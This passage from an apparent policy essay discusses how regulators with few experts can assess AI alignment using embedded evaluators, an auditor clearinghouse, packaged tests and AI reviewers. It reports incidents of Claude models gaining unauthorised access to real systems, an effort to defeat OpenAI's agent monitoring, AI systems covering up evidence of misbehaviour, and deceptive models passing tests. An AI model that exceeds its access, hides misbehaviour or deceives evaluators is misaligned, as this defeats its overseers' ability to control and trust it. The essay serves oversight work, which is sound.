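An outside evaluator can do most of the assimilation. It can also help with recognition, sometimes before it has examined anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. In August, while preparing transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic discovered a set that the search had missed, which contained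 a fourth incident, from January. The company already had the experts and the records, but preparing to share the records with an outsider led it to look again.

Some evaluations take little labour. According to METR's *Updates*, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. The work took about 30 working days in total, though few people could have done it. METR also raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, roughly seven times CAISI's annual appropriation. Governments that rely on evaluators may therefore have to compete with them for the same recruits.

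Giving outsiders access to secrets also carries a risk. In 2026, attackers stole a METR key for using public models and later probed METR's publicly accessible infrastructure. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but having embedded staff with access to several labs would make it a more attractive target.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has, and it is too close to the company. METR acknowledges that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges thinks that rules like those for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

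An embedded evaluator cannot replace the application step, because it can tell a lab to fix something but only the lab or a regulator can make it happen. The effect of social ties is harder to judge. Someone who has spent years around lab researchers may be slow to suspect them, but will also understand them much better than a stranger would. METR's published criticisms are evidence against the view that it just approves whatever Anthropic writes. The best protection is probably to have other evaluators with different backgrounds, and Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

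### Who chooses the auditor

In September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic says the signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after that, so the first auditors may start work before anyone has decided what they should check.

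The accord is voluntary, and a government without experts might struggle to tell a thorough audit from a lenient one. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that companies either test their own models or choose who does. It proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, assign one to each audit, and fund the work through an industry fee. An auditor that didn't depend on a lab for its next contract would have less reason to please that lab.

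The federation compares AI with cars, toys, aircraft and drugs, which independent bodies test. Crash testers already know how to crash a car and what to measure, whereas Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies' claims are often too vague to verify. Cotra, who contributed to METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in, would prefer evaluators to investigate open questions and publish as much of their evidence as possible. Competing labs could then try each other's methods, and outside scientists could judge which evaluators were good.

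The clearinghouse could help a body with few experts by choosing a supplier for it, and published evidence could help by letting it rely on other scientists' judgement. Accreditation could already cover an auditor's finances, security and basic competence. But it would be premature for the clearinghouse to certify that a model had passed an alignment audit, because a ministry might think the certificate settles a question that researchers still dispute.

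A clearinghouse would also need its own experts to write the standards and recognise bad work. One well-staffed clearinghouse could serve dozens of agencies, which would be much cheaper than hiring a full team for each. But the proposed fee is opt-in, so the labs that most need an audit might stay out.

### Tests that somebody else has written

Making research easier to use can also help an organisation with few experts. In the earlier worked example, reducing the field's difficulty from 80 to 20 let the smaller organisation absorb 40 findings instead of 12, without adding staff.

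Software can make some expertise less necessary. UK AISI's Inspect is free software for writing and running tests of AI models. Anthropic's Petri lets a user describe a situation in ordinary language. One AI model then acts it out with the model under test, and another scores the conversation. An official with some programming skill could use tools like these to run a test that a research group would once have had to build from scratch.

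DualChem shows how government and industry can divide the work of building a benchmark. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that government officials chose chemistry as the subject and Scale AI developed the test under its partnership with CAISSI. The test's 600 questions cover chemistry with both harmless and dangerous uses. The partnership was 20 months old when Scale published this first benchmark, so packaging expertise as a test can be slow. DualChem also measures misuse rather than alignment, and alignment is probably harder to turn into questions with agreed answers.

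Its results are easy to misread. The best of about 30 models answered roughly 67% of the questions correctly, but a higher score is worse here because it means that a model could give more help to someone making a chemical weapon. Scale also found that models usually answered even when they had recognised a question as potentially dangerous. An official would have to read those questions and answers to know whether the models were right to help. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said the government would still have to analyse the results and decide what to do.

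Fenkell also said that models learn and "overfit" to widely distributed tests, so Scale kept its data private. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NIST's platform also grades models on exclusive data. Keeping the data private protects the test but undermines one of the main attractions of packaging. The organisations with the fewest experts can't simply download a secret benchmark, and outside scientists can't check its questions for mistakes.

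Tests also go out of date. Software built in 2025 around the standard questions for emergent misalignment would now pass models that still misbehave when a prompt resembles their training data. It would keep producing scores, but they wouldn't reveal the problem.

Even a frontier lab can run a ready-made test badly. All four incidents in Anthropic's assessment happened in security evaluations that the same outside partner had built. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the open internet. Anthropic missed the error for months, so a ministry with no technical staff should be wary of running such tests alone.

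Packaging therefore helps most with assimilation. It can also help an organisation apply a finding, because software can run the same check on every model without anyone having to remember to. But someone still has to recognise that the check is relevant and notice when it has stopped working.

### AI systems as readers

AI systems can now read an alignment paper, explain it to a lawyer and write much of the code needed to repeat its experiment. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic's researchers use an unreleased model to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering tasks. Similar help could be the cheapest substitute for expertise at an agency that has no experts.

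An AI system could also help with recognition more than a contractor can. It could compare every new paper with every safety report in the agency's files and flag, for example, that page 40 of one report relies on a test the paper has discredited. It would miss an unwritten understanding between two departments, but it would cover far more of the files than any official has read.

The hard part of using AI for review is knowing whether it missed something. Anthropic's first search for security incidents relied on an AI agent and overlooked the set of transcripts that contained the fourth incident. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of these for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. People could not realistically have done that review, which would have taken them about 480 working years at five minutes per transcript.

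The second search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. This is reassuring, but a search that could detect only 80% of such incidents would still have a 41% chance of finding all four. The four also came from similar tests, and Anthropic knew about them when it designed the search, so they may have been easier to find than an unfamiliar kind of incident.

An agency without experts could check an AI reader in much the same way, by hiding known faults in a set of documents and counting how many the AI finds. To be 95% confident that the AI catches at least 95% of faults, the agency would need to plant 59, and the AI would have to find them all. Officials with no technical training could run this check. But a specialist would have to invent 59 faults as subtle as the real ones, and the result would apply only to faults of that kind.

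There is also a conflict of interest, because the strongest AI systems come from the companies that regulators have to assess. Anthropic's risk report includes Claude's review of the company's misalignment assessment. Such a review may catch real errors, but a regulator shouldn't treat it as independent. Using a competitor's model could mean sending one company's confidential records to another. An open-weight model on the regulator's own computers would avoid this, but it would be somewhat less capable and the regulator would need staff to run it. METR has also warned that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, which is a serious problem if one of them is the reviewer.

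For now, the safest way to use AI systems is to have them point to evidence that a person can check. If a system reports an outdated test on page 40, for example, an official can easily open that page and see whether it is there. A system's general verdict that a developer's argument is sound is much harder to check, and an agency without experts would mostly have to trust it.

### What a buyer still has to know

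An organisation that buys expertise still has to ask a useful question, choose somebody to answer it, and judge the answer. Each of these tasks takes much less time than doing the research but requires some knowledge of the field.

Deciding what to ask is probably the hardest task to delegate. A regulator that asks an evaluator whether a model is safe will get an answer too general to act on. It should ask instead whether the model breaks more rules when researchers suppress its internal signal that it is being tested, and whether a control experiment rules out damage to the model as the cause. To ask this, one person must know about the finding, the developer's claims and the decision the regulator has to make. Cohen and Levinthal's argument about "the same minds" seems most convincing here, because two people who each know half of this may never realize that there is a question to ask.

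A buyer needs less technical knowledge to choose a supplier if it knows whom to ask. A clearinghouse or a scientific panel could help. Repeatable tests could also help. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told TechCrunch that such tests matter alongside access and expertise. If a second evaluator repeats a test and gets a different result, even a lay reader can see that something is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, since both may have made the same mistake.

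To judge the answer, the buyer needs to ask what evidence they would see if the reassuring conclusion were false. In *nostalgebraist's shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist raised this worry about Anthropic's documentation for Claude 4 Opus, wondering whether a deceptive, misaligned model would have produced the same observations. As a made-up example, suppose a model has a 10% chance of being deceptive, and an honest model would pass a certain test 95% of the time.

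| Chance that a deceptive model would pass | Chance that the model is deceptive, given that it passed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 9.5% |
| 50% | 5.5% |
| 10% | 1.2% |

The buyer learns almost nothing from the pass in the first row, although it would look the same in a summary as the pass in the last row. Anyone can learn to ask an evaluator for the number in the left-hand column, but judging whether the answer is plausible takes someone who understands how models can defeat tests.

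This core of in-house staff can be small. Suppose a regulator commissions 12 experiments a year and spends 15 working days on each: three to frame the question, two to choose a supplier and ten to judge the result. The total is 180 days, or about one person's working year. If the regulator ran the same experiments itself, at the 160 working days each assumed earlier, it would need nearly ten people.

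One specialist would be a risky minimum, because if that person left, the regulator would lose all its expertise and have nobody to choose a good successor. Two or three specialists who work closely with the enforcement lawyers would be much safer. They would also need the right to see confidential evidence, since even excellent specialists can't do much with a report whose most informative parts are missing. An office that supervises many companies would need more people, but still far fewer than if it did all the research itself.

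A lab needs a larger core than this because it has to change its own training systems. The accidents with written reasoning suggest that even simple advice is hard to apply without detailed knowledge of those systems, which an outside reviewer would often lack.
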